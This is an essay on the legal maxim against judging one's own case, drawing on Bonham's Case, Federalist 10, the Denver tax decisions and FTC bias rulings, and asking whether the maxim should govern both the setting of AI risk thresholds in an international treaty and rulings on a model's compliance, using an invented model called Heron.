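# Whether the rule against judging one's own case applies to setting AI risk thresholds as well as to judging compliance

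## The maxim against judging one's own case, and the difference between making a rule and deciding a case

*Nemo iudex in causa sua*, a maxim of Roman and common law, means that no one may be judge in their own case. Lawyers have mostly applied it to judges and to officials who act much as judges do. It is far less settled whether it also applies to people who write rules, and this matters for proposals to govern artificial intelligence by international agreement. Such an agreement would need people to decide how much risk from an AI model is too much, to test models, and to rule on whether a given model or company complied. The leading AI powers and their companies have a stake in all of this work, and they also hold much of the knowledge it requires.

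### The maxim and the reasons for it

The classic text is one sentence in Justinian's Code (3.5.1), the sixth-century collection of Roman imperial law. Scott (1932), in *The Enactments of Justinian*, translates its opening as "no one shall act as judge in his own case" and dates it to 378. The emperors who issued it also barred anyone from interpreting the law for himself. They gave only one reason, that the opposite would be very unjust, and did not mention lawmaking.

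In England the rule developed case by case. Yale, in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, traces it to an assumption of the earliest writers on English law that a case needs a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge, who must be three different people. Orth (2023), in *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, cites an example from the fifteenth-century lawyer Sir Thomas Littleton. The custom of a certain manor allowed the lord to seize cattle that strayed onto his land and keep them until the owner paid whatever damages the lord himself assessed. Littleton objected that a lord who had lost a halfpenny could demand a hundred pounds.

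The maxim is usually justified on grounds of accuracy and fairness, and Thomas Hobbes gave both arguments in a passage of *Leviathan* (1651) that Vermeule quotes in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012). The accuracy argument is that people presumably act for their own benefit, so a judge with a stake, like Littleton's lord, will get more cases wrong. The fairness argument is that equity gives both sides the same advantages, so if one party may judge, the other must be allowed to judge too, even if the first happens to be a perfectly good judge. The loser therefore has a grievance on fairness grounds even when the judgment is right.

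The two reasons need not apply together. The fairness argument applies only when there is an opponent who did not get to be judge, but the accuracy argument applies whenever someone has a stake in what they are deciding. A person with money at risk can misjudge a general standard as easily as a lawsuit.

A separate question is how large the judge's stake must be. Vermeule arranges the situations by their distance from a core case, in which the judge is a named party to the suit. Next comes a judge with a financial interest. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest common law court, confirmed that the rule covers such a judge even if he is not a party. The US Supreme Court's standard example is *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), where a mayor tried people for breaking the state's prohibition law and received part of the fines on top of his salary. Further out are cases where the money would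 go to the judge's friends or relatives, and then cases where a ruling would add to the power of the judiciary or the government as a whole, of which any one judge has only a small share. At the outer edge no actual stake is necessary, as under the federal statute that requires US judges to withdraw whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned".

Lawyers have also applied the maxim to people and bodies other than judges. Sir Edward Coke used it against a college of physicians in 1610, and James Madison later used it against legislative majorities. In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), the US Attorney General had certified that a federal employee facing a lawsuit was acting within the scope of his job, which would have made him immune. The Supreme Court invoked the maxim because it saw her as a judge in her own cause. Vermeule calls this highly strained, since at most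 she was favouring other federal employees. A government that certified its own company's AI model would be in a similar position, probably with more at stake.

Vermeule argues more broadly that the maxim is a half-truth. Many American legislatures set their own members' pay and draw their own districts, and many agencies decide cases they have brought. Sometimes no impartial body exists, so whoever holds the power will be judging their own case. In other situations an impartial body exists but knows too little, because the people with a stake in a subject have the most reason to learn about it. He concludes that a conflict of interest is not enough reason to reject a proposed institution. One must also ask whether the conflict is avoidable, and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

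This is a fair warning, though his examples are of different kinds. A legislature that sets its own salaries is making a general rule about itself, whereas an agency that rules on a case it has brought is deciding the case of a particular person. Someone could accept the first and still object to the second.

### Interest, prejudgment and withdrawal

Interest and prejudgment are different forms of bias. An interest is a stake in the outcome, usually money, power or legal position. Prejudgment means having made up one's mind before hearing the matter, with or without a stake in it. Schwartz (1995), in *Bias in Webster and Bias in Administrative Law*, a survey of bias in American agencies, illustrates both with boards that license optometrists. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), an Alabama board charged optometrists with misconduct because they worked for a corporation. Only members of an association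 that excluded such employees could sit on the board, and the board members had an interest because they stood to gain if their corporate competitors lost. A member of another board showed prejudgment when he announced before a hearing that a Dr Reid "would be losing his license", though he may have had no financial stake in the outcome.

In the later case of *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), however, the Supreme Court let stand a Texas law that gave two-thirds of the seats on the state's optometry board to members of one professional organisation. Schwartz reconciles the two decisions by pointing out that the Alabama board had already begun proceedings against particular people, while the Texas board had not. If he is right, people with an interest may sit on a regulatory body, but the objection to them becomes strong when they take up a particular person's case.

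The law cannot treat every prior opinion as prejudgment. Judge Jerome Frank observed that if a fair trial required a judge with no preconceptions, no one had ever had one and no one ever would. So a judge known for severity in armed robbery cases may still try one, and a judge who forms a low opinion of a defendant from the trial evidence is not normally considered biased. The problem becomes serious when a decision-maker commits in advance to a view of the disputed facts. American courts have tolerated this much more in officials who write rules than in officials who decide cases, as litigation over the Federal Trade Commission shows.

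The usual remedy is recusal, or withdrawal from the decision. The equivalent for a state with a vote in an international body is abstention. In 1845 an English court held that a single interested judge on a panel makes its decision void, even if a majority of disinterested judges supported it.

Recusal has an exception, the rule of necessity, under which a disqualified decision-maker may act when no one else has the power to. Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, quotes a court's summary: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". American federal judges have relied on it to hear lawsuits over federal judges' own salaries. Vermeule doubts that hearing these cases is necessary. He argues that the court could decline to hear the case and leave the judges to the political process, like anyone else with a grievance about pay. The best defence he finds is that such suits protect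 the courts' independence from politicians who might cut salaries in revenge. That defence depends on the suit's benefit to the public, so it would not cover every body that has no disinterested members.

### Two tax disputes in Denver

Rule-setting lays down a general standard for future cases, while adjudication decides how a standard applies to an identified party on particular facts. American lawyers still distinguish the two using a pair of disputes over property taxes in Denver, Colorado. The outcome of both disputes depended on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking property without due process of law.

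The earlier case began with the paving of a street. Denver's charter let the city charge the cost to the owners of the adjoining land. Once the work was finished, the city clerk published a notice that the council would hear any written objections filed within thirty days. Wolfe Londoner and other owners filed a long list of objections, including that the charge was "outrageously large" and that individual lots had not benefited by the amounts assessed against them. The council then met in a specially called session, without telling the owners, and confirmed the charges.

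In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver*, Moody (1908) wrote for a Supreme Court majority that voided a tax assessment on landowners for paving a street. He reasoned that when a legislature leaves it to a lesser body to determine whether a tax is due, how much, and from whom, the taxpayer must have a chance to be heard before the amount becomes final. Filing papers was not enough, because the owners had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief" and, if need be, by informal proof. But the city could make the earlier decision to pave the street and create the tax district without hearing the landowners, provided that it heard them later on the assessment.

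The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* seven years later, in 1915. Two state boards had ordered a 40 per cent increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. A company that owned land there complained that it had not been given a hearing, and it lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in its adoption. Legislatures pass general statutes that harm individuals, "sometimes to the point of ruin", without hearing them first. Those individuals are protected by their power, immediate or remote, over the people who make the rule. Holmes distinguished *Londoner* because it involved a relatively small number of owners, each exceptionally affected "upon individual grounds".

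That last phrase contains two tests, which lawyers have used ever since. One is generality, meaning whether the decision covers an open class or a few identifiable parties. The other is the type of fact the decision depends on. Legislative facts are general facts that bear on policy, such as whether assessors across a whole county have been undervaluing property. Adjudicative facts concern what one party did or is, such as whether new paving made Londoner's corner lot more valuable. People can usually contribute most on adjudicative facts, because those facts are about them.

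The Denver cases concerned the right to be heard, not the right to an impartial decision-maker, and neither involved a biased official. But American courts have used the same distinction between making rules and deciding cases for both rights. According to Schwartz, the strict rule against bias applies when an agency adjudicates but not when it makes rules. Holmes, however, excused the lack of a hearing because Denver's taxpayers had some power over the people who taxed them. People in a country outside an AI treaty would have no comparable power over the states that wrote the treaty's thresholds.

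The tests can also point in opposite directions. Courts traditionally class the setting of utility prices as legislative, yet the price often binds a single company. In 1994 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma refused to disqualify a commissioner from a telephone company's rate hearings, although he had been secretly informing for the FBI in an investigation that involved the company's employees. The court held that rate hearings were legislative, so judicial standards of neutrality did not apply. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case. Schwartz, who had filed a brief urging it to do so, calls the Oklahoma decision egregiously wrong. He argues that when only one company's rates are at issue, the decision affects it virtually as a judgment would, and he cites an 1884 case over San Francisco's water rates in which the justices expected an impartial tribunal. His argument is persuasive on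 the substance, and it suggests that labelling a decision "legislative" does not settle whether the decision-maker must be neutral.

### The stages of an AI risk regime

An international regime for AI risk would have five stages: setting the threshold, writing the test procedure, running the evaluation, ruling on compliance, and imposing or waiving consequences. Lawyers call setting rules quasi-legislative when the body doing it is not a legislature, and deciding cases quasi-adjudicative when the body is not a court. The five stages are hard to sort into these two categories, as an invented example shows.

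Suppose the member states want to stop AI models from helping amateurs make biological weapons. A company in one of those states is finishing Heron, a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time. Engineers expect Heron to raise untrained volunteers' scores on a set of laboratory-planning tasks by about 22 percentage points.

The states begin with a risk threshold, a line beyond which a model's risk is unacceptable or triggers duties. They could state it in expected harm or in training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They choose capability, and ban the release of any model that improves volunteers' scores by more than 20 points. This looks quasi-legislative, because the ban covers every present and future developer and the choice of 20 depends on general facts, such as how often good planning leads to a working weapon. But if Heron and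 two rivals are the only models near the line, everyone involved knows which developers a threshold of 25 would spare. The states are then in a position close to that of a commission setting one telephone company's prices.

Next, experts write the test procedure. They decide how many volunteers to recruit, what the comparison group may use, and whether testers should switch off the model's refusals. The procedure applies to all models and requires technical judgment, so writing it again seems like making a rule. Yet if Heron adds 12 points with its refusals on and 22 with them off, the choice between those settings determines Heron's result before anyone has tested it.

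Testing the model to find out what it can do produces adjudicative facts about Heron alone. The evaluators do not formally rule on anything, though, and American law requires less neutrality of officials who gather evidence and bring charges than of judges. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a labour official to impose a child-labour penalty even though the money would reimburse the official's own department, because the job was closer to a prosecutor's than a judge's. An administrative law judge then heard the case and reduced the penalty. But if nobody repeats or reviews the test on Heron, the evaluators' score will in practice be the ruling.

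A ruling on compliance is the stage most like the paving dispute, because it concerns one named model with a score of 22 against a limit of 20. But if the score has a margin of error of three points and the threshold's drafters forgot to deal with margins, the body that rules on Heron must decide how to treat doubtful results, and its answer will guide every later case. A judge can have an interest in that kind of rule. In *Aetna Life Insurance v. Lavoie* (1986), which Vermeule cites, the US Supreme Court found a violation of due process because a state judge had helped create a precedent that would affect a similar lawsuit of his own.

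Finally, someone must impose the consequences or waive them. An order blocking Heron's release looks like a decision in a case, because it applies to one company on the basis of one model's score. A waiver may rest on much broader grounds, such as the expectation that countries outside the regime are about to release equally capable models, and the next company whose model crosses the threshold will ask for the same treatment. Public law also often allows officials to show mercy to people they have an interest in helping. Vermeule points out, for example, that a US president can pardon friends, family and advisers. A member state that voted to waive the ban for Heron could defend its vote as a policy judgment, but Heron's competitors could reply that the state had decided a case in favor of its own company.

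## Dr Bonham's Case and Federalist No. 10: whether lawmakers are judges in their own cause

### The College of Physicians

*Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), in which Coke ruled against the College of Physicians, is the leading common-law precedent for the maxim that no one should judge their own case. The College is a good test of how the maxim applies to AI regulation because it did several of the jobs that an AI regime would have to assign to someone. It examined doctors, licensed them, and fined and jailed people who practised without its permission.

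Coke's report of the case, reprinted in *The Selected Writings and Speeches of Sir Edward Coke* (2003), describes these powers. Henry VIII had incorporated the London physicians by charter in 1518, and Parliament later confirmed the charter. One clause barred anyone from practising medicine in London, or within seven miles, without a licence from the College. An offender forfeited £5 for each month of practice, half to the King and half to the College. Under a separate clause, the College elected four members a year, known as the censors, to supervise the city's physicians and punish bad practice by fine or imprisonment.

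Thomas Bonham had a doctorate in medicine from Cambridge. In 1606 the censors examined him, found his answers inadequate, fined him £5 and told him to stop practising. He carried on, so they summoned him again, and when he failed to appear they fined him another £10 and ordered his arrest. In November he appeared before them and said he would keep practising without their permission, because they had no authority over university doctors. They sent him to prison until they or their successors chose to release him. He spent seven days there and sued for false imprisonment.

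Coke, then Chief Justice of the Court of Common Pleas, and two colleagues found for Bonham, partly because of how they read the charter. They held that the power to fine and imprison belonged to the clause on bad practice. Bonham's offence was practising without a licence, which fell under the other clause and carried only the £5 forfeiture. Coke gave five reasons for keeping the two clauses apart, and the fourth was the maxim that no one should judge their own cause. The censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" at once. They would be judges because they passed sentence, ministers because they issued the summons, and parties because half the forfeiture went to their College.

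He then claimed, much more broadly, that the common law will treat an Act of Parliament as void when it is "against Common right and reason". He gave the example of an Act that let a lord hear every lawsuit arising in his manor. Even under that Act, the lord could not hear a suit to which he was a party. Historians still disagree about whether Coke meant that courts could strike down statutes.

Almost everything in the judgment concerns punishment. The charter also allowed the College to make ordinances, and Coke did not object to that. He left the licensing rule standing too. His closing directions to the College kept the penalty for unlicensed practice at £5 a month but required the College to recover it "by the Law". This meant suing for it, so the College could keep its financial stake as long as somebody else was the judge.

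Coke's silence about rule-setting proves less than it might seem to, because the King and Parliament had written the licensing rule and the court never had to consider one that the College had written in its own favour. He did say that lawmakers could not appoint a man to judge his own case. The US Supreme Court endorsed the same limit in *Calder v. Bull* (1798), listing a law that makes a man a judge in his own cause among those no legislature may rightfully pass. This limit restricts what a law may contain, whoever votes for it. States negotiating an AI treaty could respect it and still choose a threshold that suited their own companies, but they could not write into the treaty that each state would rule on its own companies' compliance.

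It is harder to say whether the College's power to decide who deserved a licence made it a judge in its own cause. Its members were physicians who stood to lose patients to newcomers, much like the optometrists on the Alabama board, yet the only interest Coke mentioned was the College's share of the forfeiture. He left the College its power to examine, so a court hearing its suit for £5 would ask whether the defendant had a licence, which the College would already have decided. Bonham's lawyers argued that Cambridge doctors did not need one. Of the judges who sided with Bonham, Daniel accepted this argument and Warburton rejected it. Coke, who had studied at Cambridge, gave no opinion on the point, though he compared the universities to a fountain and the College to the small rivers that flow from it.

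Coke was stricter about how the censors used the powers they did have. Whenever they fined or imprisoned anyone, they had to keep a written record and give a definite cause. A prisoner could then contest that cause in an ordinary court, since he had no other remedy. So even where the College could lawfully punish, its findings of fact would not be final.

### Madison's extension to legislatures

James Madison applied the maxim to lawmakers, which Coke had not done. In *Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay urging Americans to ratify the new Constitution, he repeated the maxim and the accuracy argument for it, then claimed that it applies "with equal, nay with greater reason" to a body of men. He wrote that many of the most important acts of legislation are "so many judicial determinations" about the rights of large groups rather than single persons. One of his examples was a law about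 private debts. Such a law settles a dispute between creditors and debtors, and the legislators voting on it are themselves creditors and debtors.

A likely reason for the word "greater" is that a higher court can usually overrule a biased judge, whereas a majority in a legislature can outvote the people it is wronging.

Madison's argument bears on the distinction that the Supreme Court later drew in the Denver tax cases. Holmes thought that the number of people affected mattered, because a large number cannot all have a hearing. Madison accepted that legislation affects more people but denied that this makes legislators less biased. A creditor who votes on a debt law has the same motive as a creditor who judges a lawsuit over a debt.

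Vermeule calls this use of the maxim at least doubly metaphorical, since legislators vote instead of judging and their stake in the outcome is mostly indirect. He adds that it may be triply metaphorical if the interest belongs to a faction as a whole and not to its individual members. He is right that Madison stretched the maxim, but the accuracy argument still largely applies to legislators. The fairness argument is weaker, because in a legislature the debtors have votes too. They have a strong complaint only when they are a permanent minority.

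Madison's remedy also differed from the one for judges. He could not ask every interested legislator to withdraw, because a law on debts or taxes affects nearly everyone and almost no one would be left to vote. (A court in that position would invoke the rule of necessity.) He did not count on legislators to be impartial either. In No. 10 he relied instead on a large republic, with so many different interests that no single one could easily form a majority. In No. 51 he added rivalry between the branches of government, so that ambitious officials in one branch would check those in another. Vermeule reads the essays together and concludes that Madison's remedy for a biased legislature was to make it compete with equally biased institutions.

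Vermeule does not think the cure works, because nothing guarantees that officials will pursue their institution's interests rather than their own or their party's, or that competition among institutions will produce impartial laws. One can add that biases offset each other only when they point in different directions. If the two leading AI powers both have companies that would profit from a lenient threshold, their rivalry in other matters will not make the threshold stricter.

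Madison wanted a firmer safeguard than rivalry when legislators had a personal financial interest in a decision. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787 he called it "indecent" for members of Congress to set their own pay out of public money. He did not want the state legislatures to pay them either, because that would make them dependent on the states. He proposed fixing the amount in the Constitution, perhaps by tying it to the price of wheat. Most of the other delegates thought this unworkable or feared that stating a salary there would turn people against the whole plan, and they let Congress set its pay by statute.

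### When a legislator must stand aside

Legislators do have a narrow duty of recusal. Thomas Jefferson, who presided over the Senate as Vice President, wrote in his 1801 manual of procedure that a member whose private interests are concerned in a bill or question "is to withdraw". His reason was the maxim that no one should be a judge in their own cause, which he counted among the fundamental principles of the social compact.

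The Supreme Court relied on this history in *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011). Michael Carrigan sat on the city council of Sparks, Nevada. A close friend who had managed his election campaigns was a consultant to a developer that wanted the council's approval for a casino. According to City Ethics, which comments on local government ethics, Carrigan asked the city attorney whether he could take part and was told he could. He disclosed the connection and voted for the casino. The state ethics commission then censured him under a Nevada law. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules state public officials recusal rule constitutional* (2011) reports that the law requires officials to abstain when their "commitment in a private capacity to the interests of others" would materially affect their judgment.

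Carrigan replied that the First Amendment protects voting as a form of speech. The Court ruled against him unanimously. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that a legislator's power to vote "is not personal to the legislator but belongs to the people", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Pol with Developer Ties Had No Free-Speech Right to Vote on Project*. Scalia also pointed out that members of the House of Representatives were under a recusal rule when they voted to send the First Amendment to the states.

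So the maxim has applied to American legislators from the beginning, at least as a rule that legislatures impose on their members. *Carrigan* is weaker support for applying it to rule-setting in general. The Court held that Nevada may require recusal, not that the Constitution demands it. The vote was also about one developer's project, so although the Court treated voting as a core legislative function, the council was much closer to deciding a case than a legislature passing a tax code would be.

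Jefferson's phrase about the private interests of a member has to mean stakes that are unique to that member, or nearly so. If it covered every interest that a member shares with a large class of people, nobody could vote on an income tax. The rule therefore does not cover Madison's factions. Applied to an AI treaty, it would exclude a delegate who owned shares in the company developing Heron, the invented model from the earlier example. It would not obviously exclude the delegate's government, even if that government expected large tax revenues from the company.

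### Reasons for exempting lawmakers

Interested majorities may make rules even though an interested judge may not decide a case. One common justification for this difference is that lawmakers must live under the rules they write. A legislator who votes for harsh penalties for drunk driving may one day face them herself, which gives her some reason to be moderate.

This works when lawmakers expect a rule to burden and benefit them about as much as it does other people. A tax on carriages formally applies to everyone but costs a legislator without a carriage nothing. Congressional pay has the opposite defect, because it applies equally to all members and so might tempt all of them to raise it.

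Making lawmakers obey their own rules also protects people only against rules that are too harsh. When the danger is that a rule will be too lenient, it makes the bias worse. Factory owners who must obey the emissions limit they write have a motive to set it high. Likewise, the state where Heron's developer is based would have a reason to argue for a looser threshold, while the harm from a misused model could fall on people anywhere. This seriously weakens the argument that the drafters of AI thresholds should be exempt because the thresholds will bind them too.

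Another defence is that lawmakers do not know whom a rule will affect. A judge knows the parties, but a legislature writing a rule for the next thirty years cannot name most of the people who will gain or lose by it. When lawmakers really do not know, they have no stake in the outcome, which is a better protection than being bound by the rules they make.

Lawmakers can often predict how a rule will affect them, even when they are writing a constitution, so their ignorance may not protect the public. When the Philadelphia delegates debated congressional salaries, Benjamin Franklin warned that the public might accuse them of having "carved out places for ourselves", since some of the younger delegates would probably become senators. Legislators who draw their own electoral districts can predict the effects even better, because they know how each neighbourhood votes, and they move the lines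 accordingly.

Rule designers can create some uncertainty where there is none. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election, so a member who votes for a rise cannot be sure of receiving it. The original Constitution bars members from taking a federal office that was created, or whose pay was raised, during the term for which they were elected. Vermeule doubts that the pay amendment restrains members much, because most win re-election and can choose a safe moment for the vote. Delay may be more effective in a field that changes quickly. States that agree on a threshold to take effect next month can probably name the developers whose models will be close to it, but they may have little idea who those developers will be if it takes effect in five years.

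Lawmakers also answer to voters, unlike most judges with life tenure. Roger Sherman, another delegate at Philadelphia, relied on this when he said he feared that Congress would set its pay too low rather than too high. Everyone would notice a rise, and members would want to look frugal.

Sherman's argument holds only if voters can see and understand a decision and can punish legislators for it at an election. Voters can see and understand salaries more easily than most decisions, but they would not see and understand a choice about whether testers should switch off a model's refusals. Districting fails the second condition, because legislators who choose their voters weaken the elections that were supposed to restrain them.

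Madison's account of faction implies a deeper limit on accountability. Elections discourage legislators from serving themselves at their constituents' expense, but not from serving their constituents at the expense of a minority, which voters may well reward. A government that argued for a lenient AI threshold to protect jobs at home would be giving its voters what they wanted, while people abroad who bore part of the risk would have no vote against it.

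The last defence is that everyone affected has a say. Under Hobbes's fairness argument, one party may judge only if the other may judge too, and a process in which all the parties vote meets that condition.

Vermeule gives an example of how judging one's own cause can work. The early rounds of local tennis tournaments have no referees, so each player calls the balls that land on her side of the net. Both players are judges in their own cause, but each can retaliate against a bad call, so each has a reason to be honest. Vermeule warns that the arrangement is fragile. Players see the ball as they would like to see it, and their calls become more self-serving towards the end of a match, when their opponents have little chance left to retaliate.

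Shared decision-making can stand in for impartiality only if all the people affected take part, have enough power to defend themselves, and have some expectation of dealing with each other again. A majority vote gives a permanent minority a say but not much protection. Unanimity protects everyone present, but it also lets the party with the most to lose from a strict rule hold out for a weak one. Neither protects people who are left out of the decision. If the few states with frontier developers negotiated a treaty, they might be able to check each other's claims, but the other countries where their models were used would have no say.

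### Whether anyone can avoid judging their own case

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron challenges the maxim on another ground, that a court with the final say about people's rights judges its own case just as a legislature would. He is answering the claim that courts should have the final say because legislatures would be judging the limits of their own power. Unless appeals go on forever, Waldron argues, some person or institution must have the last word, and whoever has it is ruling on the acceptability of their own view. Justice Joseph Story had made a similar point in 1816, when state officials objected that the US Supreme Court would be the judge of its own authority over state courts. He wrote that the final decision "must rest somewhere" and that wherever it rests, someone can abuse it.

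Vermeule accepts the argument with one complication. A country could avoid having a single final judge by letting its legislature and its courts each interpret the constitution for themselves, with neither able to bind the other. But each body would still be ruling on its own powers, so the system would have more violations of the maxim, and the best one can hope for is that the two check each other.

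Waldron's reply refutes the view that moving a decision to a court or an international panel abolishes the problem of self-judging. It does not show that all final decision-makers are equally compromised, because some have a financial stake in the outcome and others do not. When the Court of Common Pleas found for Bonham, it also ruled on the extent of its own authority over the College, so in Waldron's sense it was judging its own case. But it did not stand to collect half of the forfeiture. A treaty that must give somebody the last word on whether Heron complies can still choose people who own no part of Heron.

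Vermeule's own argument is broader. He considers two ways to defend the maxim despite its many exceptions. Its defenders could keep its wide scope but treat it as a weak principle. He readily accepts this version, because the maxim would then be one value to weigh among others. Or they could keep its full force but limit it to judges who are parties to the case or have a direct financial interest in it, which would leave all other conflicts open to compromise.

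He thinks this narrowing of the maxim fails, and *Bonham* is his main evidence. The College's conflict was institutional, because it claimed power to punish people under a scheme from which it benefited. Modern American agencies that investigate, prosecute and decide the same case have much the same conflict. The narrowed maxim must therefore either prohibit both conflicts, in which case it is not narrow, or allow both, in which case it leaves out the most famous case in its history. He adds that the narrowed maxim does not hold even at its core, because federal judges hear lawsuits over their own salaries.

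An obvious reply is that *Bonham* does involve a financial interest, because Coke called the censors parties on account of the forfeiture. Vermeule answers that the money presumably went to the College's treasury and not to the censors themselves, and that a share of the fines cannot explain what was wrong with the power to imprison. The treasury point is not very strong, since members of a small professional body benefit from its funds. His point about imprisonment is better, although the censors had used prison to enforce a licensing rule that did bring the College money.

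He also does not test whether the maxim could apply strictly to adjudication and more loosely to rule-setting, whatever kind of interest is involved. *Bonham* would clearly fall under the strict application, because the censors were punishing a named man for what he had done. Coke's remedy fits this distinction, since it let the College keep its rule but required it to go to court for the penalty.

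American practice fits this version fairly well, though the line between rules and cases would need its own exceptions. Legislators set their own pay and draw their own districts with few formal restrictions. Expelling a member is a decision about one person, and the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote for it. By custom, members do not vote on their own expulsion. But when a party asks a federal judge to withdraw from a case for bias, she rules on the motion herself. Higher courts can review her ruling, though they defer to it, and nobody reviews a Supreme Court justice's refusal to withdraw.

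Vermeule thinks the search for the right scope is a mistake in any event, because impartiality always competes with other things a well-designed institution needs. One is expertise. A panel of outsiders could draw electoral districts with less bias, but legislators know things about their communities that they could not easily write down for a panel. Another is independence. Alexander Hamilton told the Philadelphia delegates that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid", and if the Convention had let the President set Congress's salaries, it would have removed one conflict of interest but created a worse one. The third is activity, which the founders called energy. The President can pardon traitors, even though some might be his own accomplices, because a quick offer of pardon can end a rebellion and a legislature may take too long to make one.

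He advises comparing the biases of all the bodies that might realistically make the decision, including the supposedly neutral one. Whoever appoints an independent commission usually has an interest in its decisions. In 2011 the governor and senate of Arizona removed the chair of an independent districting commission, and the governor accused her of favouring the other party. Vermeule draws on James Landis, who defended American agencies in the 1930s, to make a similar point about courts. Judges with no stake in a regulatory case might still bring to it the political opinions of an earlier generation. Taking a decision away from an agency could therefore replace interest with prejudgment.

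Designers should then ask whether another protection would work while leaving the decision with the interested party. Vermeule's best example is the two-thirds rule for expelling members of Congress. Madison proposed it because he feared that a bare majority would expel its opponents. Gouverneur Morris objected that a few members could then block a deserved expulsion, but the Convention adopted the rule. Congress kept control of its own membership, and a faction needed far more votes to misuse that power. Similarly, a president who pardons his accomplices can escape punishment but cannot stop Congress from removing him. A group of states could adapt the supermajority rule to AI by requiring more votes to loosen a threshold than to tighten it. Coke's insistence on written records and review by another court was a similar protection for cases in which the censors did have power to punish.

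Much of this is persuasive, and it is hard to see how anyone could design an AI regime without the comparisons Vermeule recommends. But he does not fully deal with a weakness in his approach. He concedes that the balance cannot be struck in the abstract and that designers will mostly have to rely on "informed guesswork". Those designers are often interested parties, like Franklin's future senators, and can be expected to guess in their own favour. A company or government that wants to judge itself can always say that outsiders lack its expertise or would slow things down. A firm rule is valuable partly because it stops people from making that argument in their own case.

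The balancing also has trouble accounting for the fairness argument. Suppose a state is the best-informed judge of its own company's model and makes fewer mistakes on average than an international panel would. A rival company that loses before that state can still object that its competitor's government decided the matter, and a low error rate does not resolve this objection. The objection is weaker in rule-setting if the rival's government also had a vote on the rule, which is one reason to treat setting rules differently from judging compliance.

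Finally, most of Vermeule's substitute protections depend on existing institutions. Elections restrain Congress when it sets its pay, and impeachment limits the damage from corrupt pardons. He says the case for adding a precaution depends on which ones are already in place. States writing an AI treaty would start with far fewer protections, and would have to agree on new ones while knowing whose companies those protections were likely to restrain.

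## The US Federal Trade Commission: different bias standards for rules and for cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency for consumer protection and competition. To act against unfair or deceptive advertising, its five commissioners can charge one company and decide the case themselves, or they can write a rule for a whole industry. In two disputes of the 1960s and 1970s, companies complained to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that an FTC chairman had made up his mind in advance. The court agreed when the chairman was deciding a case and disagreed when he was helping to write a rule. Judge Edward Tamm wrote both opinions, so a change of author does not explain the difference.

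Both disputes were about prejudgment. The companies did not claim that either chairman would profit from the outcome. American law is much stricter with rule-makers who have a financial stake in the rule.

### The charm school speech

The D.C. Circuit decided the earlier dispute in *Cinderella Career & Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1970). The FTC had charged the school with deceptive advertising, including a claim that its courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. A hearing examiner, who acts as trial judge in such cases, heard fifty-two witnesses over sixteen days and ruled for the school on every charge. FTC staff appealed to the commissioners.

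In March 1968, while the appeal was pending, Chairman Paul Rand Dixon gave a speech to a newspaper association about the advertisements its members accepted. He gave "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school" as one of his examples of dubious advertisements, and said advertising managers were "savvy enough to smell deception when the odor is strong enough". Seven months later, Dixon and his colleagues reversed the examiner on six of the thirteen charges and ordered the school to stop the practices.

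Dixon had not named the school, but the court still found that he should have withdrawn. Under Tamm's test, an official must withdraw if a neutral observer could believe that he had "in some measure adjudged the facts as well as the law" before hearing the particular case. The school therefore had to show only that an outsider might think Dixon had partly decided the case, not that his mind was closed.

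Tamm reasoned that a commissioner who has taken a public position may find it hard to abandon, even if the evidence turns out to be against him. He accepted that the FTC may issue a press release saying it has "reason to believe" a company broke the law, because bringing charges is part of its job. But he considered a speech by someone about to rule on those charges different. The court sent the case back to the FTC both because Dixon had participated and because the commissioners had openly disregarded the testimony and relied on their own reading of the advertisements. Tamm wrote that Dixon's participation alone would have been enough.

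### The campaign against children's advertising

In April 1978 the FTC proposed a rule on television advertising to children. The rule would have banned all advertising aimed at children too young to understand what an advertisement is for, and some advertising of sugary food to older children. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already campaigned on the subject for months. He had spoken of the "moral myopia of children's television advertising" and told *Newsweek*, "I am committed to taking action." In a letter to the head of the Food and Drug Administration, he called children's advertising "inherently unfair", though the FTC was only about to investigate whether it was unfair.

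Associations of advertisers and toy makers asked Pertschuk to withdraw. He refused, saying that the standard for adjudication did not apply to rulemaking and that he had in any case talked about an issue, not about the companies objecting to him. The other commissioners supported him in a vote he did not take part in. The associations then sued, and Kellogg, the cereal company, joined them.

They won at first, when Judge Gerhard Gesell of the federal trial court in Washington barred Pertschuk from the proceeding in November 1978. His decision depended on a 1975 statute, the Magnuson-Moss Act, which added some features of a trial to FTC rulemaking. Opponents of a rule could cross-examine witnesses on certain disputed facts, and a court had to strike the rule down if substantial evidence did not support it. Gesell concluded that the procedure was "neither wholly legislative nor wholly adjudicative"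 (quoted in Rabkin, *Rulemaking, Bias, and the Dues of Due Process at the FTC*). He therefore applied the *Cinderella* test, and thought Pertschuk's remarks failed it by a wide margin.

The D.C. Circuit reversed him in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). Tamm rejected the idea of a hybrid proceeding. Under American administrative law, he wrote, an agency is either making a rule or deciding a case, depending on the purpose of the proceeding. Congress can add cross-examination to rulemaking to improve the agency's information without turning the proceeding into a trial. He relied on a 1973 Supreme Court decision about the fees railways paid for using one another's freight cars. The majority in that case classed the order as rulemaking because it applied to every railway, even though the dissenters pointed out that it could devastate a particular line.

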